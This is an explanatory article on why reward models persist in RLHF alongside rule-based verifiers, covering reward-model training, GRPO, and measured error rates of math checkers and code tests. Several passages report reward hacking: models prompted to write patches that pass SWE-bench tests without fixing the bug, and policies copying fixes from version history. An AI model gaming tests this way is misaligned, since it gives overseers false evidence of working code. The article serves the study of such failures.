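# Why reward models are still used in RLHF when math and code have verifiers

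## What are reward models and verifiers, and why did one seem to make the other unnecessary?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write responses that people prefer. People compare responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Since about 2024, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train language models on mathematics and programming. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program called a verifier, which compares a final answer with a known one, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns pass or fail.

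Reward models remain in use, sometimes in the same training run as verifiers, even though verifiers seem better in almost every respect on problems with a known answer. This is partly because the two compute different things.

### How reinforcement changes a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and it draws each token from a probability distribution. Reinforcement shifts those probabilities. The model in training, which the field calls the policy, receives a prompt and writes one or more responses. Something scores each response. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the loop starts again with fresh samples from the adjusted model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, reduces the update to a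 product of two terms, given here for a whole response:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ writes that response. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make the response more likely. $\Psi$ is a number for how good the response was. The weights move in that direction if $\Psi$ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The update works the same way whether the score used to compute $\Psi$ comes from a person, a learned model or a short program.

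### Scoring with a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of the next word. Its input is a prompt and a response, without a reference answer.

Its training data are comparisons. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline; the other tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. A labeller picks the polite one. The label holds a choice and no score, so developers need a rule that connects the two, and nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which comes from an older literature on how people choose between options. It sets the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response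 $y_l$ at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability over all the labelled pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model currently gives the polite reply 1.5 and the curt one 0.5. The difference is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model in effect predicts that 73% of people would choose the polite reply. The loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the prediction would be 27% and the loss 1.31, so training pushes the weights towards the right order and a wider gap. Adding 100 to both scores would change neither the prediction nor the loss. A score therefore has meaning only relative to other scores on the same prompt, and 1.5 can't be read as a probability that the response is true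 or as a mark out of ten.

The policy then trains to maximise the score, minus a charge for moving away from the model it started as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

In this formula, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. If the policy is now ten times as likely as the frozen copy to write a given response, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the formula subtracts 0.23 points from the reward. The average of that logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the subtracted term is called the KL penalty.

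Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, included the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. A reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons, so its scores are unreliable on text unlike anything in that set. Without the penalty, the policy may learn to produce bad text that scores high. This is called reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure.

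### Scoring with a verifier

A verifier replaces $r(x,y)$ with a far simpler function that returns 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. The reward for a correct response can be set to another value. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, used 10 and kept the rest of the RLHF objective unchanged, including the KL penalty.

If a math problem has the reference answer 1/2 and a policy writes a page of working that ends on 0.50, the checker must first find the answer in the page. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) required the policy to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could extract it. On grade-school problems, *Tulu 3* took the last number in the response. The checker then normalises the answer by stripping spaces and dollar signs, dropping trailing zeros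 and turning typeset fractions into plain ones, so 0.50 becomes 0.5. Finally, it compares the result with the reference. A character-by-character comparison of "0.5" with "1/2" fails, but a numerical comparison passes, and so does a symbolic one, in which an algebra library parses both sides as expressions and tests whether they are equal. The checker never examines the working, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation.

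For code, the verifier runs the program on a suite of tests. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the policy writes a loop that starts its running maximum at zero. The program correctly returns 3 for the list 3, 1, 2. For −4, −2 it returns 0 instead of −2, so it fails the suite and gets no reward, though some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed. Without the test with negative numbers, the faulty program would have received full reward.

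Getting good tests can take work. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the team collected 7,655 problems from the competition sites Codeforces and AtCoder, which do not publish their tests. So they prompted a language model to write programs that generate test inputs, used correct submissions to throw out invalid tests, and kept the tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions.

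Verifiers can also grade multiple-choice answers and check whether a response follows instructions that a program can test, such as a length limit. They can check proofs too if the policy writes them in a formal language such as Lean, whose software confirms each step. The DeepSeek team left ordinary written proofs out of its training data because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

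### Comparing responses within a group

The raw reward makes a poor $\Psi$. On an easy problem nearly every response earns 1, and a response that merely does what the policy always does there deserves no special reinforcement. What counts is how far a response beats expectation on its prompt, a quantity called the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, estimates the expectation with a further learned network, usually about as large as the policy itself. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without that network. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the expectation:

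$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures their spread. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. If a verifier gives 0/1 rewards to four attempts at one problem, the advantages are as follows.

| Rewards of the four responses | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
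|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When one response succeeds and the other three fail, the success is strongly reinforced. When all four succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the reward doesn't change the weights and the computation spent writing the responses is wasted. Developers therefore select problems by difficulty. Manning's *Reasoning & Inference-Time Scaling*, the publisher's overview of another chapter of Lambert's book, describes the common practice as keeping problems that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

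GRPO doesn't need a verifier, though people often mention the two together. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes the original formulation, in which a reward model scored the group of responses. Reward-model scores behave differently from verifier scores in the formula because they seldom tie. Four responses with scores of 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.3 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, because dividing by a small standard deviation stretches small gaps. Training pushes the model just as strongly whether those gaps of 0.1 reflect quality or noise.

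### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker produces a false negative when it rejects a correct response and a false positive when it accepts an incorrect one. Here are invented counts for 100 responses.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 54 | 6 (false negatives) | 60 |
| Incorrect responses | 2 (false positives) | 38 | 40 |

Recall is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, here 54 of 60, or 0.90. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, here 54 of 56, or 0.96. Work on noisy rewards, such as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tends to use rates within each row instead, which here are a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Youden's index, $J$, is the rate at which the checker accepts correct responses minus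 the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones, here 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. $J$ is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin toss.

Precision depends on the policy as well as the checker. When the same checker grades harder problems, on which only 20 of 200 responses are correct, and its error rates stay the same, it accepts 18 correct responses and 9 incorrect ones. Its precision drops from 0.96 to 0.67. Precision measured on easy problems can therefore overstate the checker's precision on hard ones.

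These counts also require agreement on what "correct" means. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that if the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. Reward models return a number, so applying the counts to them also requires somebody to choose the cutoff above which a response is accepted.

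### One word for several things

The literature uses "verifier" and "reward model" loosely, and readers can easily mistake claims about one kind of scorer for claims about another. The kinds differ in whether the scorer is given a reference answer and in where its standard of judgment comes from.

| Source of reward | Has a reference? | Where its standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | No | Training on comparisons by people, or by a model standing in for them |
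| Correctness reward model | No | Training on responses with right/wrong labels, usually in math |
| Verifier | Yes: an answer, a test suite or a formal statement | Fixed rules, or execution of the code or proof |
| Model-based verifier | Yes: an answer | A language model's reading of whether the response matches |
| LLM judge | Usually not | A prompt to a general language model, with no special training |

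Some reward models, called generative reward models, write out a judgment before they give a score or a choice. An LLM judge may use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, by marking each criterion and combining the marks into a score.

A model can judge a response much more easily when it has a reference answer, because it only has to decide whether, for example, "x = 3, y = 1" and "(3, 1)" are the same answer. Without one, it must in effect solve the problem, or at least recognise a good solution, and its mistakes will tend to be concentrated in problems it cannot solve.

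DeepSeek's papers call some verifiers "reward models". Guo and colleagues refer to their answer-matching rules as a "rule-based reward model". The *DeepSeek-R1* supplement uses "generative reward model" for a language model that received the question, the reference answer and a response, and judged whether the response was correct. By function this was a model-based verifier, a term Gupta and Joshi use for any language model that judges against a reference, whether prompted or specially trained.

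### From InstructGPT to DeepSeek-R1

RLHF came into general use in language models through InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 reworking of GPT-3, and became famous with ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. They trained the reward model on rankings for some 33,000 prompts, then used PPO to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

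The prompts were mostly requests for open-ended writing and conversation, for which no answer key could exist. Answers in math and code can be checked, however, and by 2024 several groups had trained models on answer matching or on the results of running code. *Tulu 3* named this practice RLVR and made it one stage of a general training recipe. Its verifiers covered about 30,000 prompts: grade-school math, competition math, and instructions with mechanically checkable constraints. The 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on the grade-school benchmark GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. Both models had already been trained on human-style preferences before this stage.

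DeepSeek-R1 took the claim to a larger scale. OpenAI had released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024, and Manning's overview credits the two systems together with popularising the approach. Guo and colleagues trained their first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying GRPO to a base model fresh from pre-training, with 16 responses per question, skipping the usual stage of imitating human-written answers. The reward came only from rules, one for the correct answer and one for the format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team used no learned reward model, reporting that such models were open to reward hacking in large-scale training and that retraining them required more computation and complicated the pipeline.

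### The case for dropping the reward model

That result strengthened an argument that was already attractive in theory. A reward model requires annotators, data collection and its own training run, and some of that work has to be repeated when the policy changes enough to write things the reward model has never seen. A verifier requires answer keys or tests, which often already exist for school and contest mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, credits RLVR with removing both the subjectivity of RLHF and the cost of gathering its data. That subjectivity is significant, since the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training labels agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. An answer-matching rule gives the same verdict every time anyone reruns it.

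The deeper argument is that verifiers are harder to game. A reward model is a neural network with blind spots that nobody can list in advance, and reinforcement learning in effect searches for outputs it overrates. A rule that compares two integers has far fewer flaws to exploit. On this view, the policy can reliably raise its reward only by solving the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the advantage of RLVR over RLHF as "the absence of reward model error", and Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey which held that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Practice changed along with this belief. The KL penalty had served to keep the policy where the reward model's scores could be trusted. Manning's overview lists removing or relaxing it as common in reasoning training, since a reliable reward lets the policy explore. *Tulu 3* reports that, for grade-school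 math, the verifier's verdicts alone did better than verdicts combined with a reward model's scores.

Some of these claims need qualifying. Rule-based checks save more on labour and graphics processors than on time. The *DeepSeek-R1* supplement notes that they tend to run slowly, and the team had to schedule them alongside other work to hide the delay. The *Tulu 3* comparison also covered only one general reward model on one narrow task.

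But the argument as a whole is sound wherever its two assumptions hold. The first is that the request has an answer to check. Guo and colleagues did not think every request does. They kept reward models for general requests in the final DeepSeek-R1, and wrote that a dependable reward is difficult to construct for tasks such as writing. The second is that the verifier judges the answer correctly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes only one way this can fail, which is that an incorrect response passes, as when code exploits a weak test suite. A verifier can also give a correct solution no reward, for example when it compares strings and finds 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2.

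## How often do math checkers and code tests give the wrong verdict?

Math checkers tend to reject correct answers, while code tests tend to accept faulty programs. A math checker accepts an answer only if its rules can match it to the reference, so it rejects correct answers written in a form the rules don't cover. A test suite accepts any program that passes its tests, including faulty programs that happen to work on the few inputs it tries.

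On widely used math datasets, common checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject between 5% and 22% of correct ones. Error rates for code are harder to measure because they depend on how thorough the tests are and how hard someone looks for a wrong program that passes.

### Correct math answers that checkers reject

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives two examples of correct answers that a rule-based checker rejected. One problem asks for the size of an angle. The reference answer was π/4, and the model answered 45°, the same angle in degrees. The other problem asks for the number of points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross. The reference answer was $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four corners out of n, and the model gave the equivalent formula n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

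A math checker needs a rule for converting each equivalent form of an answer into the reference answer. Programmers can add rules for some forms, but they cannot list every form that a correct answer might take. For example, {2, 1} is the same set as {1, 2}, and "180 minutes" means the same as "3 hours". Checkers rarely accept wrong answers because a wrong answer passes only if the rules turn it into the reference answer, which seldom happens by accident.

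Huang and colleagues tested how often checkers reject correct answers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four math datasets used for reinforcement learning and collected 8,000 responses from four language models. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing it with the reference answer, and two people who independently labelled 1,000 examples nearly always agreed with its labels. They ran three popular checkers on the responses of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and repeated the test on general-science questions from fields such as physics and finance. The table gives each checker's recall, which is the share of correct answers it accepts.

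| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face (Math-Verify) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers, and precision was at least 0.99 on all four math datasets and at least 0.98 on general science. They report an average recall of 86% for rule-based checkers, but that figure is only for the VERL checker, which mostly compares strings. The other two can parse mathematical expressions and average 92% to 93% recall on the same math data. All three have poor recall on science questions, where answers take more varied forms.

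Recall was also lower for stronger models. The Hugging Face checker accepted 92% of the correct responses from the two models that reason at length, and a larger share from the two weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that only the stronger models can solve the more complex problems, and that the rules fail more often on answers to those problems. A policy gets stronger during training, so recall measured at the start may overstate recall at the end.

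### What share of rejected answers were correct?

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined only rejected answers. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified four times, and a widely used checker called Prime Verifier graded the responses. Among those that gave a final answer in the required box, it rejected 226,000. Two other language models compared each of these with the reference answer, and Xu and colleagues counted a response as correct only if both models accepted it. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

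This figure is a share of the rejections, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of the model's responses. False negatives are a much smaller share of all correct responses. The model gave four responses to each of 250,000 problems, or about a million in total, so the checker accepted at most about 774,000. If all of those were correct, it rejected 87,000 of 861,000 correct responses, or about 10%. The rate would be somewhat higher if many responses lacked a boxed answer and so never reached the comparison. Cai and colleagues found a similar rate for a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Gupta and Joshi report that result as 10.4% false negatives and no false positives.

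The error rate varies between problem collections. In CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejections were mistakes. Across the whole dataset, the most common cause was ordinary language in the response or the reference, which string rules and algebra libraries handle poorly. Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as writing the interval (2, 5) as 2 < x < 5. When Xu and colleagues later trained models on 5,000 of the harder problems, false negatives made up about 20% of responses on average.

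### How a checker's settings change its verdicts

Some of these errors are easy to fix. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested checkers without model responses by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or converting a fraction to a decimal. Any checker that rejects such a rewrite is wrong, so nobody needs to judge the answer separately. Xin tested four configurations, including two settings of Math-Verify, the Hugging Face checker in the table above.

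| Configuration | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| String, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions that it could not parse |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

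By default, Math-Verify reads LaTeX, the markup in which language models usually write formulas. In this setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of its failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause one. Math-Verify's two settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. Among harder cases, the default setting rejected 37.5% of rewritten sets, and the string normaliser rejected 25.4% of conversions between fractions and decimals.

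The second configuration in the table accepted every equivalent answer it could process but returned no verdict on the other 12.7%, usually because it could not parse them. If the training code treats a crash as a failed check, those correct responses receive no reward.

These percentages don't measure how many correct answers a checker rejects in training. About half of Xin's rewrites changed only spaces or punctuation, and a real model may rarely write its answers that way. On actual model responses, Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify accepted 88% to 95% of correct math answers. Xin also invented 2,000 of the reference answers to get enough sets and intervals, and without those the range narrows to between 57.5% and 88.3%. But the audit does show that readers can infer little about a checker's error rate from its name unless the developer also gives the settings.

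Xin also found one clear false positive. The configuration that compares numbers allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, which is sensible for rounding but means it accepts 10,001 for a counting problem whose answer is 10,000. When Xin tried answers that were off by one, this configuration rejected all of them when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. The other three configurations rejected every one. The near-perfect precision of math checkers therefore depends on choices like this tolerance, and a careless setting can make a checker accept wrong answers for a whole class of problems.

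### Wrong programs that pass the tests

The faulty program for finding the largest number in a list would have passed a test suite with no test on negative numbers, and short suites have many such gaps. MBPP, a popular set of short Python tasks, averages 3.1 tests per task.

Adding tests exposes many incorrect programs that passed the original tests. MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP, averages 105.4 tests per task. For HumanEval, another set of short programming tasks, Liu and colleagues multiplied the number of tests by 80. Gupta and Joshi report that measured success rates then fell by as much as 28.9%.

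But some programs that fail extra tests are not wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used the original MBPP tests as the reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and collected the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests. Zhang reviewed them under written rules and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The share was 45% for a second model and 63% for a third. Extra tests can themselves be faulty, and the public issue tracker for MBPP+ lists wrong tests and wrong reference solutions. Counting every failure on the extra tests as a false positive may therefore overstate the problem by a factor of about two. In Zhang's run, the false positives raised the training reward but had little effect on accuracy on new tasks.

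Good tests are hard to make, even for well-documented problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) started with 12,275 competition problems with both correct and incorrect human submissions. The team re-ran the submissions to find wrong ones that the original tests had accepted. Like the DeepSeek team, they then had a language model write programs that generate test inputs, and used human solutions to filter out bad tests. This added 430,215 correctness tests. A new failure could still mean that the test was invalid, the submission was mislabelled as correct, or the problem was unsuitable. After filtering for all three, the team kept 2,723 problems, less than a quarter of the original set.

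### Passing the tests on larger software tasks

Developers also train models to fix bugs in real software projects, where the tests cover a much smaller part of what the program does. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 such tasks. Each has a description of the bug, a human-written fix (the gold patch), and tests that a correct fix should pass.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to cheat on 49 of these tasks. Each model saw the bug description, the tests and part of the gold patch, and had to write a patch that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran the patches and compared their behaviour with the gold patch's on other inputs. One successful cheat applied its security settings only to the exact file names in the test.

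With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests for 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the gold patch. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The tests were the same in both cases, so these figures depend heavily on the attacker's skill. Not every difference from the gold patch is an error. If only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug description count, the rates drop to 8.2% and 21.8%.

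Gupta and Joshi give a higher figure for this benchmark, 28.5%, which they took from an earlier version of Rajan's paper. In the current version, Rajan compares every passing patch with the gold patch and finds that three tasks that had looked easy to cheat on accept only the correct fix.

Rajan estimated how often a model writes a wrong patch that passes the tests when it is trying to solve the task rather than attack the tests. The patches came from the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, whose developers had kept each example because its patch passed. Rajan ran 873 patches that were not identical to the reference fix, and 19.4% of them gave a different result from that fix on a case that the bug description covered. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in output order. A language model reviewed the evidence and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be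 wrong fixes. When a second model's review was added, the figure was 6.4% if both reviews had to call a patch wrong and 10.5% if only one did. In R2E-Gym, another training set, the share judged wrong was 5.4%.

These lower figures better indicate what ordinary training data rewards, though no human checked the labels. The patches also came from finished examples, so they don't show what a policy would write after many rounds of reinforcement learning against the same tests.

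### Correct programs that fail the tests

Tests can also reject correct programs, usually because they check for something that isn't in the task description. OpenAI engineers found many cases when they audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. In one task, the model has to make a tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developer wrote as part of the fix. The task description doesn't mention that name, so a working solution that uses any other name fails before any test can run. The tests for another task cover three bugs that the original developer fixed at once, but the task description includes only one of them.

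According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features the description didn't mention. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

That 59.4% applies only to 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Problems with unfair tests are more likely to end up in this group, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of all 500, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. SWE-bench Verified is used to measure finished models, not to train them, but developers build training tasks in much the same way, by taking a past change to a project and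 reusing its tests.

Newer benchmarks have similar problems. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, and others covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers named weak coverage as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, but an automated review put that share at only 4.1%, so weak tests may be easier to overlook than strict ones.

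Training environments have similar faults. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run in which the developers merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks. Some R2E-Gym tasks had no problem statement. In SWE-Gym, the policy could earn the reward by copying the correct fix from the project's version history.

Having a language model write more tests doesn't necessarily help. When Rajan asked one to write tests that would block the cheating patches, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the gold patch. Such a test replaces a false positive with a false negative. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) saw a related effect in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, where they used model-written tests to select code for ordinary fine-tuning. Requiring a solution to pass two tests instead of one improved the trained model, but requiring three or four made it worse, and the stricter filter removed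 a disproportionate number of hard problems. Human annotators also found mistakes in the tests and substantial gaps in their coverage.

Math checkers tend to err by rejecting correct answers, and code tests by accepting incorrect programs. This pattern holds for short programming tasks with a few tests. On larger tasks, the same test suite may accept code with a serious fault and also reject correct code for not using a function name that the task description never mentioned.

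### Wrong reference answers

A verifier can also give the wrong verdict because its answer key is wrong. If the correct answer to a problem is 14 and the key has 12, even a perfect checker will reject every correct response and accept every response that answers 12. The measurements by Huang and colleagues cannot detect errors in the key, because their labels record only whether a response matches it.

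Errors in references are common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi collect several figures:

- About 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval are wrong. Developers often run a reference solution to get the expected outputs for new tests, so a mistake in it can spread to the tests.
- About 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a set of human judgments on individual steps of math solutions. Developers use labels like these to train reward models, which can then learn the same errors.
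- In a sample of tasks that ask for a database query, 62% had annotation errors.

Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang found the problem by accident. Zhu and Kang wanted to study training on bad data, so they built a set of wrong labels from model answers that had been marked wrong. But 16.4% of these answers were correct, and had been marked wrong because either the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

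The reference solution to a coding task, called the gold patch, can also deviate from the task description. Rajan found 15 patches that differed from the gold patch because they followed the description more closely. A verifier that treated the gold patch as the standard would mark those patches wrong.

Wrong reference answers are hard to find, because checking one means solving the problem again. Xu and colleagues found three problems whose reference answers were wrong, only because they had two strong language models re-examine responses that the checker had rejected. An audit of rejections would never include a response that agrees with a wrong reference, because the checker accepts it.

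### Formal proofs of the wrong statement

Formal proofs seem to avoid most of these problems. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof, doesn't have to match answer formats or rely on tests that could miss some inputs. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, provided that nobody has added a false axiom.

But someone first has to translate the original problem into a formal statement, and the kernel can't check the translation. For example, suppose a faulty translation reads "every real number x with x² = −1 is greater than 7". No real number has a square of −1, so the statement is vacuously true and trivial to prove. A policy that proves it earns the full reward without solving the intended problem.

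A faulty translation can also make a problem impossible. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so the statement that (a/b) × b = a is false when b is zero and a is not. If the translator omits the condition that b is not zero, no proof exists, and even a policy that could solve the original problem will fail.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used sets of Lean problems and several modified copies. Its automated checks produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings that somebody would need to review, but software confirmed 398 findings, including false statements with a known counterexample and vacuous theorems. Results on corrected subsets showed that the defects had raised some reported scores and lowered others.

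Translation is riskier when a model does it automatically, which is necessary to use Lean on ordinary math problems at scale. Gupta and Joshi report on a pipeline that translates a model's answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong. Simple rules that compare a final answer with a key have 99% precision, even though they are much less rigorous than Lean's proof checker.

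## How often do reward models score wrong answers as right?

Studies have put the rate at 2% to 53%, and one large language model that judged solutions without a reference answer accepted 83% of a strong model's mistakes. The figure depends heavily on which wrong answers a study uses. Reward models usually catch arithmetic errors in a math solution. They do much worse on the mistakes that capable models tend to make, where each line seems to follow from the one before but the answer is wrong.

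All of these studies used problems with known answers, so the researchers could compare each verdict with the truth.

### Why a wrong answer can get a high score

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or by 5. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, but 10 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 50 + 20 − 10 = 60. A policy that doesn't subtract the overlap writes a tidy solution that ends with 50 + 20 = 70.

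The solution's two counts and its addition are correct, but it leaves out a step and gets 70 instead of 60. A verifier rejects it just by comparing 70 with the reference answer. A reward model isn't given the reference answer, so it has to detect the missing step to give the solution a low score.

Training doesn't guarantee that a reward model learns to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its loss falls whenever it scores the better response in a pair higher, whatever the reason. If correct solutions in the training data also tend to be more fluent, better laid out or contain more familiar steps, the model can lower its loss by learning those features instead. *RRM* (2024), a paper on training more robust reward models, gives the example of a dataset in which the longer response wins 80% of the time, so a model could reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens. A reward model that relies on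 such features can give a high score to a wrong answer that has them.

A reward model trained on comparisons also has no natural cutoff score for a correct answer, because its scores are meaningful only relative to other scores on the same prompt. Here are invented scores for two problems.

| | Correct response | Incorrect response |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 6 | 4 |
| Problem B | 2 | −1 |

This reward model ranks both pairs correctly, but a cutoff of 3 accepts the incorrect response to problem A and rejects the correct response to problem B. No cutoff classifies all four responses correctly, because it would have to be above 4 to reject the incorrect response to A and no higher than 2 to accept the correct response to B.

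A reward model's false-positive rate therefore depends on the cutoff as well as the model. GRPO doesn't need a cutoff because it compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so it would push the policy in the right direction on both of these problems. The rates in the studies below are for reward models used as pass/fail checkers, so they are a rough guide to how often a wrong response would outscore a correct one in a GRPO group.

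### A side-by-side test on problems that are hard to check

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) ran verifiers and a reward model on the same 750 responses. Three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B) produced these by each answering the 250 problems in HardVerify_Math, a set chosen to be difficult for checkers. Half of the problems, 115 from olympiads and 10 from the MATH test set, have answers in complicated formats that rule-based checkers often reject by mistake. The other 125 come from the Big-Math collection. Human experts considered them difficult, and Llama-3.1-8B solves them less than 5% of the time.

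Three of the checkers were rule-based. The fourth, TIGER-Lab's general-verifier, is a model trained to check answers. The fifth was AceMath-7B-RM, a 7-billion-parameter correctness reward model from Nvidia. It scores each response, and Tao and colleagues counted a response as accepted if its score reached a cutoff of 1, 3, 5 or 7.

| Checker | Correct responses accepted (recall) | Wrong responses accepted (false-positive rate) | Precision | Overall accuracy |
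|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: math_reward (VERL) | 10.1% | 0.3% | 97.5% | 53.6% |
| Rules: math_verify (VERL) | 68.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 83.7% |
| Rules: Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 96.1% | 67.6% |
| Model-based: general-verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% | 89.3% | 70.9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, cutoff 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 67.7% | 73.2% |
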